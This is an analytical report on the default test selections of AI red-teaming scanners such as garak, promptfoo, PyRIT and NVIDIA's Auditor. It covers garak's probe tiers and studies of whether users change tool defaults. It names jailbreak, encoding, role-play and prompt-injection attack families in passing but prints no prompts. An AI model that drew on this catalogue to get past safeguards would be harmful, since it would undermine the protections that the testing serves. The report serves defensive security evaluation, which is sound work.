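This avoids the misunderstanding that garak's wording about "all" probes can cause, because nobody can believe they ran everything. But many new users probably copy the first example they see. The Harness's introductory example has long been HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene and has nothing to do with safety. The Harness also has tasks on toxic language, social bias and hazardous knowledge, but a user who copies the first command runs none of them.

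The closest thing to a preset in the Harness is a named group of tasks. Typing `mmlu` runs multiple-choice tests in 57 subjects. Typing `leaderboard` runs the tests that the company Hugging Face chose for the second version of its public ranking of open models. Those tests cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, but include no attacks. A team that uses this group because it looks standard is in effect letting Hugging Face decide what to measure, based on tests chosen to rank models rather than to check their security.

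Once the user has named a task, its settings file supplies the remaining values, including how many worked examples the model sees before each question. The Harness's default is five for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and none for HellaSwag, although many published HellaSwag scores come from runs with ten. A user who compares a default run with one of those scores may conclude that a model is worse than it is. The Harness's defaults limit the amount of testing less than the scanners' do, because it runs all of a task's questions unless the user sets a limit.

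Each task in Inspect Evals, the companion library to Inspect, is a small program whose contributor chose the default values of its parameters. For a safety test, these can include which model grades the answers. Inspect runs each question once unless the task or the user specifies more, so it can miss an occasional failure on a single question. A task with hundreds of questions should still reveal the weakness in its overall results.

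The tools differ most in how much the user has to decide before anything runs:

| Tool | What runs untouched | What is optional | What the user must supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| garak | All active probes, with each prompt sent five times | Inactive probes, extended detectors, altered prompts | A target |
| promptfoo | The Default preset in English: five tests per plugin, plus two jailbreak versions of each | Other plugins, multi-turn attacks, more languages and user roles | A target, a description if there is no prompt to infer it from, and the text of any house rules |
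| PyRIT, framework | Nothing | Every attack method | A target, a goal, an attack and a way to score answers |
| PyRIT, command-line scanner (early 2026) | Nothing until the user names a scenario, then that scenario's default techniques and data | Other techniques and datasets | A target and a scenario |
| Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent (2025 preview) | 40 plain requests in four categories | PyRIT's techniques for disguising prompts | A target and a cloud project |
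| LM Evaluation Harness | Nothing until the user names a task, then all of its questions | Task groups, number of worked examples | A model and at least one task |
| Inspect Evals | Nothing until the user names a task, then one attempt per question | Task parameters, repeated attempts | A model and at least one task |

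## Why do maintainers leave tests out of the default run?

Garak's maintainers explain running time more fully than their other reasons for leaving tests out of the default run. In their guide to faster scans, they say a default run sends 80,000 or more requests to the target, and they warn that sending them one at a time "often takes days, sometimes weeks". At five seconds per request, 80,000 requests would take more than four and a half days. The maintainers recommend sending 32 at once to a target on a remote server, which would cut that time to about three and a half hours at best. The real gain is smaller because garak finishes one probe before starting the next and still sends the repeats of each prompt one after another. A model on the user's own machine usually can't answer requests in parallel at all.

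Requests often cost money too. In their instructions for contributors, garak's maintainers point out that each probe they accept takes users' time and money "every time they run it", and that they have to spend their own time reviewing and maintaining it. They therefore want new probes to be novel, to come with evidence that the attack works, and to contain enough prompts for a meaningful score. They look more closely at a probe that largely overlaps with an existing one. These are conditions for adding a probe to the library, but the same argument explains why a probe might be added switched off, since an inactive probe takes none of users' time or money.

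The maintainers acknowledge that a lower prompt cap makes results less accurate. They also write that sending each prompt only once can miss intermittent behaviour, so they recommend trying each prompt at least twice.

### The tier document

Other reasons appear in the document where garak's maintainers explain their tiers. They start from a question they often hear from new users and from people who don't want to tie up their hardware: "What probes should I run?" The short answer is that the top tier holds the probes to run if there is time for only a few. What makes a probe important is harder to settle, and they admit that it depends on what the user cares about. They offer three principles for ranking probes when nobody has said:

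1. Probes that indicate a security risk should generally rank higher. Security here means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its data.
2. Probes should rank higher if the attack relies on a setup that is common. Many attacks through a language model do damage only if the surrounding software has a weakness too. The maintainers contrast Jinja, a popular tool for filling in page templates, with a hypothetical template language that only ever ran on VAX machines, a long-obsolete line of computers. A model that helps attack Jinja is a problem for many more people.
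3. Probes of adversarial robustness should rank higher. These test whether a model's safety training survives prompts designed to break it. A model that outputs whatever a malicious user wants gives that user a convenient way into the rest of the system, if other weaknesses are present.

When other criteria don't settle whether a test should run by default, the maintainers also consider how common a trait is among models. Nearly all modern models can read Base64, a common way of encoding data as text, so finding one that can't is useful. If most models get middling scores on a test, another middling score adds little information.

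The document has two sets of definitions. The maintainers describe the first, which is in garak's code, as centred on models. They propose the second for people who want to protect a whole system.

| Tier | Definition in the code | Proposed definition for systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Of concern": a low pass rate, or a low score relative to other models, may be a problem. Examine the results, alert the security or alignment team, and consider publishing them in the model's documentation. | Any pass rate below 100% suggests a weakness that someone could exploit now or later. |
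| 2 | "Compete with state of the art": a low relative score may be a problem. Examine the results and consider publishing them. | A low pass rate or relative score suggests some risk to data, or too much control for attackers. |
| 3 | "Informational": the meaning depends on context. Treat the probe as tier 2 if it fits the use case. | Highly dependent on context. Turn the probe on only if you care about the property it tests. |
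| 9 | "Unlisted": the probe is duplicated, deprecated, fluctuating or non-adversarial. It is fine to ignore for now, unless it covers a content-safety issue that other assessments miss. | No security impact, deprecated, or poorly supported. |

"Low" means a pass rate below 40%, or a relative score below −0.125. The relative score is the number of standard deviations between a model's pass rate and the average of a reference set. The same result can therefore count as bad in tier 1 but not in tier 2. For example, one tier 2 probe tries to get around a model's safeguards by putting requests in the past tense. In garak's reference data from May 2025, models passed this probe 30.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points. A model that passes 30% of the time has a relative score of (30 − 30.6) / 20.5, or about −0.03, which isn't low because the reference models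 do about as badly on average. If the same probe were in tier 1, the 30% pass rate alone would be a reason to alert the security team.

The definitions of tiers 3 and 9 also serve as a list of reasons for leaving a test out: it depends on context, repeats another test, is out of date, gives unstable results or doesn't involve an attack. The maintainers' example of a context-dependent test is a probe that inspects a model's files, which is useful only to someone who has the files and doubts that they can be trusted.

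Maintainers usually document extra requirements without calling them the reason a test is off. For instance, Garak's reference page lists the access key that the live AutoDAN attack needs, but the only advantage it gives for the stored version is speed. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* is more direct, advising users to turn off the translation attack, which needs separate models, if they don't need to know whether a model's safeguards depend on language.

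Tiers also let newcomers start with part of the library instead of all of it. The top tier is selected by importance, so it will over-represent some kinds of attack and may omit others. NVIDIA therefore isn't quite right to recommend tiers as "useful for picking a small representative sample".

### How closely tiers match the default run

The active flag and the tier are separate settings, but they go together in practice. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* documents a product built on garak and lists 178 probes, with the tier of each and whether the product's default scan includes it. NVIDIA made this selection for its own product, but it matches garak's active flags in the DAN, prompt-injection and TAP modules, so it is a reasonable stand-in for garak's own default. Counting the entries gives the following totals:

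| Tier | Probes listed | In the default scan | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57 | 39 | 68% |
| 2 | 74 | 46 | 62% |
| 3 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 178 | 86 | 48% |

All but one of the probes in tiers 3 and 9 are off by default. The exception checks whether a model will print certain control codes for computer terminals. Probes in tier 1 are about as likely to be off as those in tier 2, and 46 probes across these two tiers are off even though the maintainers consider them important.

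Most of the 46 tests left out of the default scan duplicate tests that are in it. Twenty-five are longer versions of default tests, and three are live attacks whose stored versions run by default. The other 18 have no counterpart in the default scan. Six of them have an obvious obstacle: two need a model that accepts images, two inspect the files or vocabulary of a model from Hugging Face, and two (PAIR and BEAST) build their attacks during the scan.

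The other 12 are harder to explain, and NVIDIA doesn't give a reason for leaving them out. They include five ways of encoding or hiding text, three prompts in which the user plays a doctor to get around safeguards, and an attack that tries to insert commands into a database query. Some may be newer than the selection, or nobody may have changed them from garak's apparent starting value of "off".

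### Do the assigned tiers follow the principles?

The maintainers illustrate their proposed definitions by naming families of probes that should generally fall into each tier. The tiers in NVIDIA's table often differ:

| Module | Tier suggested in the document | Assigned tiers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `exploitation` (template and database attacks) | 1 | All 3 probes in tier 1 |
| `ansiescape` (terminal control codes) | 1 | 2 in tier 1, 1 in tier 3 |
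| `dan` (jailbreaks) | 1 | 2 in tier 1, 3 in tier 2, 14 in tier 9 |
| `malwaregen` (writing malware) | 2 | All 4 in tier 2 |
| `leakreplay` (repeating training text) | 2 | 6 in tier 1, 10 in tier 2 |
| `encoding` (disguised text) | 3 | 4 in tier 1, 16 in tier 2 |
| `lmrc` (slurs, bullying, quack medicine and similar) | 3 | 6 in tier 2, 2 in tier 3 |
| `fileformats` (a model's files) | 3 | Its only probe in tier 1 |

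Only 23 of these 74 probes have the suggested tier. That looks bad for the principles, but some of the mismatches have innocent explanations.

The DAN module is the easiest case because "duplicated" and "deprecated" are reasonable labels for many of its 14 tier 9 probes. Each is a single old jailbreak, and seven are numbered versions of the DAN prompt. Both tier 1 probes draw on the library of about 700 jailbreaks, so tier 1 contains most of the module's known jailbreaks when counted by prompt instead of by probe, as the document suggests.

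Age can't explain the encoding probes, since all 20 rank above the suggested tier. The most likely explanation is that the suggestions are based on the proposed definitions, while the assigned tiers still follow the definitions in the code. An encoding attack fits the code's tier 2 quite well, because it shows whether a model does worse than other models. In the May 2025 reference data, models passed the test with Ascii85, an obscure encoding, 99.8% of the time, though a pass may only mean that the model couldn't read the text. A model that often failed would stand out, even if the attack matters little to most systems. The `lmrc` probes may rank above their suggested tier for the same reason.

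The principles themselves could justify some of the higher ranks. One of the four encoding probes in tier 1 uses invisible Unicode characters, which an attacker could use to hide commands in an ordinary-looking document. Base64, also in tier 1, is common in real software. The case for the other two, UU and quoted-printable, is less obvious, since both are old formats for sending data by email.

The maintainers use the `fileformats` probe as their example of a probe that depends on context, yet it has the highest rank and is still missing from NVIDIA's default scan.

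These differences still appear in garak's current documentation. The reference page gives all 19 DAN probes the same tiers as NVIDIA's table. The documentation also puts the Base64 probe in tier 1 and the base class for a newer family of encoding attacks in tier 2, and lists that base class as inactive. One of the two tier 3 probes in `lmrc`, which tests whether a model claims to be human-like, is still in that tier.

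A probe's tier doesn't match how often models fail it, either. One tier 1 probe checks whether a model produces toxic text in response to an empty prompt, and every model in the reference set passed it every time. Another tier 1 probe hides a command in English text that the model has to translate into French, and models passed only 23% of the time. The reference data covers only the models, so it can't be used to test the second principle, which concerns weaknesses in the software around a model.

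### Where this leaves harmful content

By the maintainers' definition, "Content safety (making models say rude things) is not an attribute of security." They accept that offensive output can cost a company money and reputation. The definition is conventional, and a security testing tool needs a limited scope, but the tests it excludes cover more than rudeness. Garak has a module of questions that a model shouldn't answer, and its five probes cover malicious uses, hazardous information and misinformation as well as hateful language. All five are in tier 9 and missing from NVIDIA's default scan. Seven probes designed to elicit insults, threats, sexual content and other toxic text are in tier 3 and also left out.

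The default scan still tests for some harmful content. It includes six `lmrc` probes, the malware requests, an automated attempt to provoke toxic answers, and two role-plays in which the user asks the model to act as a grandmother and supply slurs or instructions for making dangerous substances. The two role-plays are even in tier 1, presumably because they also test adversarial robustness. A harmful request is therefore more likely to run by default if it uses a trick such as role-play. The scan mostly leaves out direct requests, which are probably how many ordinary users would ask for harmful content.

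Suppose a company runs a homework helper for teenagers and mainly worries that the model will give dangerous advice to a child who simply asks for it. The ranking is a poor guide for this company. Choosing tiers 1 and 2 won't add the unanswerable questions, so someone has to find those five probes in the list and select them by name. Even then, failures on them won't affect garak's overall score, which counts only tiers 1 and 2. The advice for tier 9 includes an exception for content-safety issues that other assessments don't cover, but it is written for companies that have other assessments. If garak is the only tool in use, the exception applies to most of what the company cares about.

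Microsoft made nearly the opposite choice in the 2025 preview of its AI Red Teaming Agent, where all 40 default prompts were direct requests for harmful content. Both companies have security teams, but their defaults barely overlap. This suggests that a company's choice of "the most important tests" depends heavily on what it means by risk.

### What the change records show

Maintainers' general principles for setting defaults are easier to find than their reasons for individual decisions. Garak's release notes for version 0.10.0 list a change that turned on a short probe in the module for hidden commands by default, and label it a bug fix. If that label is accurate, earlier default scans left the probe out by mistake, not because of a judgement about its value.

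The notes for version 0.12.0 (garak, 2025) list another change with the same label, which turned on the extended detectors by default. Only the primary detectors now run by default again, so a later release presumably reversed the change. According to the same notes, the maintainers also reset the tiers of some `leakreplay` probes with "Complete" in their names. All six of the module's tier 1 probes have "Complete" in their names, so the reset may be why they rank above the tier the document suggests.

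These entries are one-line titles without reasons, but they show that a default can change because somebody noticed an error, and that importance rankings change between releases. In *reporting*, a proposal for the tier-based score, garak's Leon Derczynski (leondz, 2025) also warned that the make-up of the top two tiers changes from release to release.

### A short default or a broad one

One argument for a short default is that users are more likely to finish the scan. A newcomer whose first run takes a week may stop it halfway and never try again. A long scan can also produce more results than a user can interpret. Derczynski's proposal describes garak's findings as spread across so many probes that judging a model takes a deep understanding of each one.

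There is little research on whether long reports put off users of AI scanners, but there is some on static analysis tools, which search source code for faults without running it. Johnson, Song and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), interviewed 20 developers: 16 professionals at one large company and four graduate students with industry experience. Fourteen complained about the tools' output. False alarms could outnumber real faults, and large projects could produce thousands of warnings. One developer found sifting through them so tiring that just seeing the list made them give up. Slow runs were another common complaint.

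However, some of the developers thought that large numbers of warnings would be less of a burden if the tools presented them better. Nineteen of the 20 said that tools often didn't explain clearly enough what was wrong, why it mattered or what to do instead, so a shorter list of warnings would have solved only part of their problem.

Christakis and Bird (2016), in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, surveyed a larger sample. They invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and got 375 responses. Developers could rank up to five complaints from a list of 15, and higher ranks counted for more. The top complaint was that the wrong checks are on by default. Developers mentioned spelling checks and rules for naming variables, which they found annoying rather than useful. False alarms came third and slowness fourth, while "misses too many issues" was second from last.

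Christakis and Bird concluded that tools shouldn't turn on all their rules by default, and suggested a small set of key rules or an easier way to choose rules. They also found that nearly three quarters of developers wouldn't wait more than a few minutes for results, and only 24% would accept a tool whose warnings were wrong 20% of the time. Some developers wanted a tool to give the same results on every run, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether they had fixed a fault. That supports garak's practice of giving a low rank to probes whose results fluctuate.

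Other answers in the same survey support broader testing. Developers split almost evenly when asked to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed faults, with 50.7% preferring fewer missed faults. Sixty percent would accept a slower tool if it caught more. Only 9% had stopped using such tools, mostly because their team's policy changed, they moved to another team or company, or they couldn't find a suitable tool. Annoying warnings are clearly common, but the survey provides only weak evidence that they make many developers stop using the tools.

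The low rank of "misses too many issues" may also reflect what developers can notice. They see every false alarm but learn about a missed fault only if it causes trouble later. Scanner maintainers who rely on complaints could face the same bias. Users will tell them that a scan took three days, but users whose default scan skipped the relevant attack may never find out.

The findings apply only partly to AI scanners. A code analyser can produce a separate warning for each suspicious line, but garak's summary groups results by probe, so turning on all 178 probes in NVIDIA's table would roughly double the number of probe results rather than add thousands of warnings. AI scanner users can probably also tolerate longer delays. Many programmers want code analysis every time they compile, whereas a team might scan a model only before a release and could leave the scan running overnight. The complaint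 about the wrong default checks seems the most likely to apply, but it supports choosing tests well rather than running fewer, since a short default can contain the wrong tests just as easily as a long one.

The remaining reason is to limit the number of requests, which justifies some omissions much better than others. Sending 256 jailbreaks from one library instead of 700 saves more than 2,000 requests and still tests the same kind of attack. By contrast, if the 12 unexplained omissions in tiers 1 and 2 had 30 prompts each and garak sent each prompt five times, they would add about 1,800 requests, or about 2% of an 80,000-request run. If each reached the 256-prompt cap, they would add about 15,400 requests, or 19%. Maintainers could make room for them by shortening other probes a little, though this would make those probes' results somewhat less accurate.

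## Do users change the defaults?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how people configure AI scanners. Researchers have interviewed red-teamers and compared the tools available to them, but none of those studies measured how many garak users turn on an inactive probe or how many promptfoo users keep the Default preset. Any answer has to rely on studies of older software, mainly static analysis tools, in which researchers surveyed developers about their settings and collected their configuration files.

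Promptfoo may well have the missing numbers. According to its *Data Handling and Privacy*, the company records the types of plugin and strategy that people use. According to its *Telemetry*, it also records whether a command runs in an automated build, but not the full configuration file. Collection is on unless the user turns it off. The company could probably use these records to estimate how many scans use exactly the default plugins, but it couldn't tell whether a user chose the preset deliberately or never looked at the alternatives. The estimate would probably be too high, because people who have turned off data collection have changed at least one default and are missing from the data.

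Public configuration files are another possible source of evidence, and they would work better for promptfoo than for garak. Promptfoo's setup page produces a file for every user, even those who accept every suggestion, so a researcher could compare each file with the default preset at the time. A default garak scan needs no file, so the garak configuration files on public code sites presumably come mostly from people who wanted to change something, and a count of them would miss users who kept the defaults.

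### What red-teamers report

The closest thing to direct evidence is an interview study from China, *Organization Matters* (2025). The researchers interviewed 17 people who test generative AI or work closely with those who do, and the main study covers the last 15. Eleven of those 15 had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available. One called them "not consistent with our needs", and another called them "not accurate".

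The interviewers asked whether people used automated tools and how helpful these were compared with human colleagues. None of the questions they quote are about settings, so it's unclear whether any of the eleven tried a different configuration before giving up. Still, the answers suggest that people who dislike a tool's default behavior may stop using it instead of changing the settings.

Some of these red-teamers worked from other people's lists. One outside expert received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether a chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, a team of four divided up a keyword list and, according to one member, discussed only the keywords they had been given. Nothing technical stopped these people from testing something else, but they kept to the list, apparently because the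 organisation treated it as the job. Two accounts are thin evidence, but they suggest that a scanner's defaults could persist in a company even where everyone knows how to change them.

Skill is a more obvious limit on whether users change the defaults. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a review of 23 tools and related resources from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that non-technical teams may be confined to the threat models that developers build in. A threat model describes who might cause harm through a system, how, and with what result. The review bases this conclusion on the fact that many changes to the tools require writing code, not on observations of teams at work.

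### A survey of people who use security tools

Like AI scanners, static analysis tools come with a long list of checks, and their makers decide which ones are on by default. In *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools Straight Out of the Box?*, Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who use security-focused static analysis tools.

The researchers began with 1,263 people, 99% of them from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Paid participants sometimes exaggerate their skills to qualify for a study, so the researchers mixed invented tool names with real ones and dropped the 260 people who claimed to have used the invented ones. Of the 1,003 who remained, 204 used SAST tools. The researchers sent them the main survey; 175 responded, and 164 answered the question about configuration.

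Of the 164 people in the paid panel, 89 (54%) had not configured their tools' rules and 75 (46%) had. Ninety-seven (59%) used a single tool, and 65 (40%) used a single tool without configuring its rules. For a random sample of this size, the margin of error would put the true share who had configured rules between about 38% and 53%. The real uncertainty is larger because a paid panel isn't a random sample.

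The survey asked "Have you configured the rule set of SAST tools?", and a developer who switched on one rule three years ago could truthfully answer yes. The share who work with a carefully tailored tool is presumably smaller than the 46% who said yes.

Respondents with less than a year's experience of SAST tools were more likely to have configured nothing (26 of 32, or 81%) than everyone else (63 of 132, or 48%). The share who had configured something didn't keep rising after the first year. It was 57 of 106 (54%) among those with one to five years' experience and 9 of 21 (43%) among those with six to ten. Part of the gap between newcomers and everyone else may come from the question, since longer-term users have had more time to change something at least once. But the first-year figure is so high that it probably also reflects how newcomers behave.

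People who used several tools were much more likely to have configured them (43 of 67) than people who used one (32 of 97). This suggests that a smaller group of engaged users run several tools and configure them, while a larger group install one tool and keep its defaults. Bennett and colleagues' figures also show that configuration rates vary by product. Of the 99 people who used SonarQube, the most popular tool, 41 had configured it, compared with 23 of the 37 who used GitHub's CodeQL.

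Users who changed the defaults switched rules on more often than off. Respondents answered separately for each tool they used, which gave 124 cases of a configured tool. They had switched rules on in 100 of these cases and off in 69 (many did both). When asked why they configured their tools, 88% ranked detecting more vulnerabilities first or second, well ahead of reducing the number of warnings.

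On this basis, Bennett and colleagues recommend that tool makers turn on every rule by default, the opposite of what Christakis and Bird concluded from their survey at Microsoft. The recommendation reflects the wishes of people who configured their tools. The 54% who left the rules alone may have been content with them or may not have known they could change them, and the survey doesn't show whether they would welcome a longer list of warnings.

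### Why studies of the same tools seem to disagree

*Analyzing the State of Static Analysis* (Beller, Bholanath and colleagues, 2016) examined 168,214 configuration files from public code sites. The files configure nine general static analysis tools, which look for many kinds of faults and style problems. The paper's summary says that the configurations "barely deviate" from the default. But Bholanath's master's thesis (2015), which grew out of the same research at Delft University of Technology, says that most configurations deviate from it.

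Beller and colleagues compared configuration files for six tools with the tools' defaults. About 88% of the roughly 125,600 files changed at least one rule, but a typical file changed only one. The 88% figure largely reflects JSHint, which supplied more than 80% of the files. The share of files that changed nothing ranged from 5.4% for JSL, a JavaScript checker, to 46.7% for Pylint, which checks Python code. JSHint had 253 rules, so a project that changed one of them left 99.6% of the list as it was.

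The few changes users make tend to be to the same rules. FindBugs, a Java tool, had eight rules that were off by default, and more than half of the FindBugs configuration files enabled two of them. This suggests that those two defaults were wrong for most people who wrote a configuration file. Most rules showed no such pattern, and Beller and colleagues concluded that most tools' defaults suit most projects.

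The 88% can't be used as the share of users who change something, because a project that runs a tool as supplied may have no configuration file and so be missing from the collection. Beller and colleagues note that developers without a file rely on the default. They also compared old files with the defaults current at the time of the study, so a change by the tool's makers could look like a change by the user. When they checked a few projects by hand, they found that makers generally added options without altering existing ones.

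People rarely edited the files after creating them. More than 80% never changed, and fewer than 2% changed more than five times. A third of the changes came within a week.

Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020) found the same habit when they surveyed 56 developers and interviewed 11 more people from industry for *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*. Asked how often they change their tools' configuration, 56% of the 55 who answered said only at the start of a project, 20% said monthly, 8% weekly and 16% never.

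Most respondents (84%) had changed something at some point, and a developer who sets up a tool on day one and never adjusts it again isn't using the default. Vassallo and colleagues read the results as confirmation that developers adopt tools as they come, but the results support a narrower claim.

That is far above the 46% in Bennett's survey. Recruitment probably explains some of the gap, because Vassallo and colleagues found part of their sample by searching for open-source projects with tool configurations in their repositories, which favours people who configure their tools. They also asked about general analysis tools, and teams tend to have firm opinions about style, such as naming and layout. With only 55 answers, chance could also explain a fair amount of the gap.

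| Study | What counts as a change | How common it was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bennett and colleagues | A developer has ever configured a security tool's rules | 46% of 164 developers |
| Vassallo and colleagues | A developer changes the configuration at least at the start of a project | 84% of 55 developers |
| Beller and colleagues, content of files | An existing file differs from the default in at least one rule | About 88% of 125,600 files |
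| Beller and colleagues, history of files | Someone edits a file after creating it | Just under 20% of 168,214 files |

Vassallo and colleagues also found that 78% of developers kept the same static analysis settings on their own machines, during code review and in automated builds. But 71% paid attention to different warnings depending on where they were working. They adapted the tool by ignoring parts of its output, which takes less effort than configuring it. The most common reason for looking at a warning was the severity the tool assigned to it, so developers still relied on the maker's judgement.

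Most of these developers adapted by ignoring output, which is easy but helps only when the defaults include too much. A garak user who doesn't care about slurs, for example, can skip those lines of the report. If the defaults leave out a probe the user needs, ignoring output doesn't help because the probe never ran.

### Why people keep what they get

The usual explanations for why defaults persist are that changing them takes effort, that users read them as recommendations and that users judge other options against them. Developers in Vassallo's survey mentioned effort, and one called it "time-consuming" to enable and configure the tools. To turn on an inactive garak probe, a user has to learn that inactive probes exist, find the list, work out what the probe tests and decide whether the result would matter, and has to do most of this before knowing whether it was worth the effort.

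Spool, who studies how people use software, illustrates implied recommendation in *Do users change their settings* (2011) with an experiment from the early days of personal computers. Several hundred people emailed in the file where Microsoft Word kept its settings. Word had more than 150 settings at the time, and fewer than 5% of the people had changed any of them.

One of the untouched settings was autosave, which saves a document at intervals in case the computer fails. It was off by default, so nearly all of these people were risking their work. Spool and colleagues interviewed some of them, and all assumed that Microsoft had a reason for leaving it off. Contacts at Microsoft later explained that a programmer had temporarily filled the settings file with zeroes, which turned autosave off. The programmer expected someone to supply the real defaults, but nobody did.

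The parallel with AI scanners is fairly close. An inactive flag in garak may also be a starting value that nobody revisited. Promptfoo explicitly advises users to stick with the Default preset when in doubt, and a newcomer who follows that advice is behaving sensibly.

According to the reference-point explanation, people judge a change by what they gain or lose relative to their current setting, and losses matter more to them than gains. Removing a jailbreak probe from a scan would then feel like giving up protection, while never adding AgentBreaker, garak's probe for agents that use tools, wouldn't feel like a loss. Bennett's respondents switched rules on more often than off, which is consistent with this explanation but equally consistent with simply wanting to find more faults. The developer studies therefore offer little support for the reference-point explanation in particular.

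Users may also keep a default because it suits them. Beller and colleagues favour this explanation for most code analysis rules, but surveys and configuration files can't easily separate satisfaction from inertia. A better test is to change the default and see whether users keep the new one. garak's maintainers unintentionally ran this test when they switched extended detectors on by default and later off again. If anyone had recorded how many users turned the detectors off during the first period, or back on afterwards, the figures would be good evidence of how much of garak's default users actively want.

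For AI scanners, satisfaction is harder to take at face value, since users rarely learn what an omitted test would have found.

### How well the comparison with AI scanners holds

Bennett and colleagues warn against generalising even from one type of static analysis tool to another, and AI scanners differ from static analysis tools more than those tools differ from each other. For several of these differences, we can at least say whether they make users more or less likely to change the defaults.

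Many users of AI scanners are new to the work. Derczynski and colleagues designed garak partly for non-experts, and more than half of the red-teamers in *Organization Matters* had less than a year's experience. Suppose that half of all AI scanner users are in their first year, and that each half configures its tools at the same rate as the matching group in Bennett's survey, about 19% for newcomers and 52% for the others. The overall share would then be about 36%. Nobody knows the real mix, but this example shows how the share in a young field could be well below 46% even if its users were no less careful.

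An extra test can also add more to a run in an AI scanner than in a code checker, where turning on another rule usually adds little. A garak probe that reaches the prompt cap adds 1,280 requests, which take nearly two hours if they are sent one at a time and each takes five seconds. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study with 22 practitioners, one participant cites the price of access to commercial models as a reason efficiency matters in large-scale tests. AI scanner users therefore have a reason to avoid the most common change in Bennett's survey, which was switching on more rules.

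But a garak run can take days, which gives users a strong reason to change the default, and the easy change is to run less. The people who ask garak's maintainers which probes to run are presumably already looking for a smaller scan. If they are typical, many garak users test less than the default scan does. Promptfoo's default, at an estimated 510 tests, gives users less reason to cut it down.

There is little evidence that running a scanner in an automated pipeline makes users more likely to keep its defaults. In Bennett's survey, the 62% of respondents who ran their tools in a pipeline were neither more nor less likely than the others to have configured them. Bennett and colleagues also cite a study of open-source projects by Zampetti and colleagues, in which every tool in a pipeline had its own configuration. A pipeline does preserve its author's initial settings, default or not, which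 is consistent with the 80% of configuration files that never change. When the author specifies nothing, a tool built on the scanner can apply the scanner's defaults. For example, Microsoft's GenAIScript, a tool for scripting language models, uses promptfoo's default plugins if a script doesn't name any.

People who scan AI models may be less likely to keep defaults, however, because they are often programmers or security specialists. Spool found that programmers and designers almost always changed their settings in Word, often changing more than 40% of them. This finding is the most quoted exception to the rule that people keep defaults, but it rests on very few people. If 400 users sent in their files and fewer than 5% had changed anything, then fewer than 20 had, and the programmers and designers must have been among them. Spool's account is also a recollection in a blog post, with no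 published data.

The static analysis studies are a better guide to programmers, because nearly everyone in them writes or manages software for a living. About half of a fairly ordinary group of developers never touched the rules, and even projects with a configuration file typically changed one rule, rather than 40% of the tool's options. Programmers may enjoy adjusting a word processor they use all day and still leave a security tool alone. The few specialists who test AI systems full time are probably closer to Spool's programmers, though the Chinese interviews suggest that many of them write their own attacks and barely use scanners.

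Users may now have a coding agent write a scan's configuration. Promptfoo includes its advice against broad first scans in instruction files, called skills, that agents such as Claude Code and Codex can load. Promptfoo's *Agent Skills for Evals and Red Teaming* calls such scans a common mistake, so the company has presumably seen agents run them, although it gives no figures.

The sample configuration on the same page, for an assistant that answers questions about invoices, has three plugins with three tests each and no strategy beyond the plain prompts, which makes nine tests by promptfoo's formula. Two of the plugins check whether one customer can reach another's records, which the older list of default plugins didn't cover. Agents remove most of the effort of configuring, and a newcomer's reluctance to second-guess the maker doesn't apply to them. If people come to set up most scans with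 agents, findings about human inertia will matter less, and the instructions that the scanner's maker writes for agents will determine much of what the preset determines now, though users may be no more involved than before.

### How far the rule holds

The claim that users rarely change defaults is true of newcomers and of individual settings, but not of developers in general. In the most relevant survey, 46% of respondents had changed something, and the other studies report higher figures, partly because of how the researchers found their subjects. Most newcomers, however, change nothing in their first year, and people who do configure a tool usually change very few settings and seldom revisit them.

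Bennett's 54% is a reasonable first guess at the share of AI scanner users who keep the default selection of tests. It is probably too low for people new to red-teaming and too high for specialists, and expensive scans like garak's may lower the share by leading users to cut tests. The guess could be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. Promptfoo's usage records could provide a measured figure for at least one tool.

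Maintainers would still have a lot of influence even if the true share were much lower. Of the 178 probes in NVIDIA's table, 92 are outside the default scan. A garak user who behaved like the typical project in Beller's collection would turn on one of those and leave the other 91 off.

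## How do defaults pass into other products and pipelines?

Many people run garak or promptfoo only through a company's AI platform, a scripting tool or a chat assistant, where the people who built the product have already chosen the tests. Red Hat's *Building trust through AI red teaming* presents this as a benefit, describing a workflow that starts with a single request and that teams can use without deep security expertise. Teams without that expertise are probably also the least likely to notice that a test is missing.

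These products control garak through the same settings a person would use. Some write a configuration file and pass it to garak, and others add options to the command. Both methods override garak's core configuration file, so garak treats the product's default like a choice the user made. If the product doesn't specify a setting, garak uses its own default.

### NVIDIA's Auditor

NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning* describes NeMo Auditor, an early-access service built on garak that can test any model connected to the company's NeMo Platform. The user creates a target (the model) and a configuration (the tests to run). The service comes with a ready-made configuration named `default`.

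In release 26.3.0, that configuration selects tests with a list of 30 entries, of which 17 are whole modules, such as `encoding`, and 13 are single probes. It sends each prompt three times, where garak would send it five times. This reduces the total from about 132,000 requests to about 79,070, but it makes occasional failures easier to miss. If a prompt draws a bad answer 20% of the time, three tries have a 49% chance of catching it, compared with 67% for five.

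The 30 entries cover the 86 probes, out of 178, that NVIDIA marks as "Default" in its table. They leave out 18 tier 1 probes, 12 of which are longer versions of default probes. The other six are two versions of an attack that gets the model to ask and answer its own harmful questions, a database attack, an encoding used in email, and two checks of a model's files or vocabulary.

The table marks a probe "Default" if it is in NVIDIA's packaged configuration, which isn't quite the same as being active in garak. NVIDIA chose the configuration's 30 entries, but garak's active flags appear to decide which probes run under the 17 entries that name whole modules. Those modules contain 106 probes, of which 73 are marked Default. Twelve of the table's 35 modules have no entry. If garak's maintainers switched on a probe in one of those 12, an ordinary garak scan would run it, but Auditor's default wouldn't.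 But if they switched off a probe that Auditor lists individually, Auditor would keep running it.

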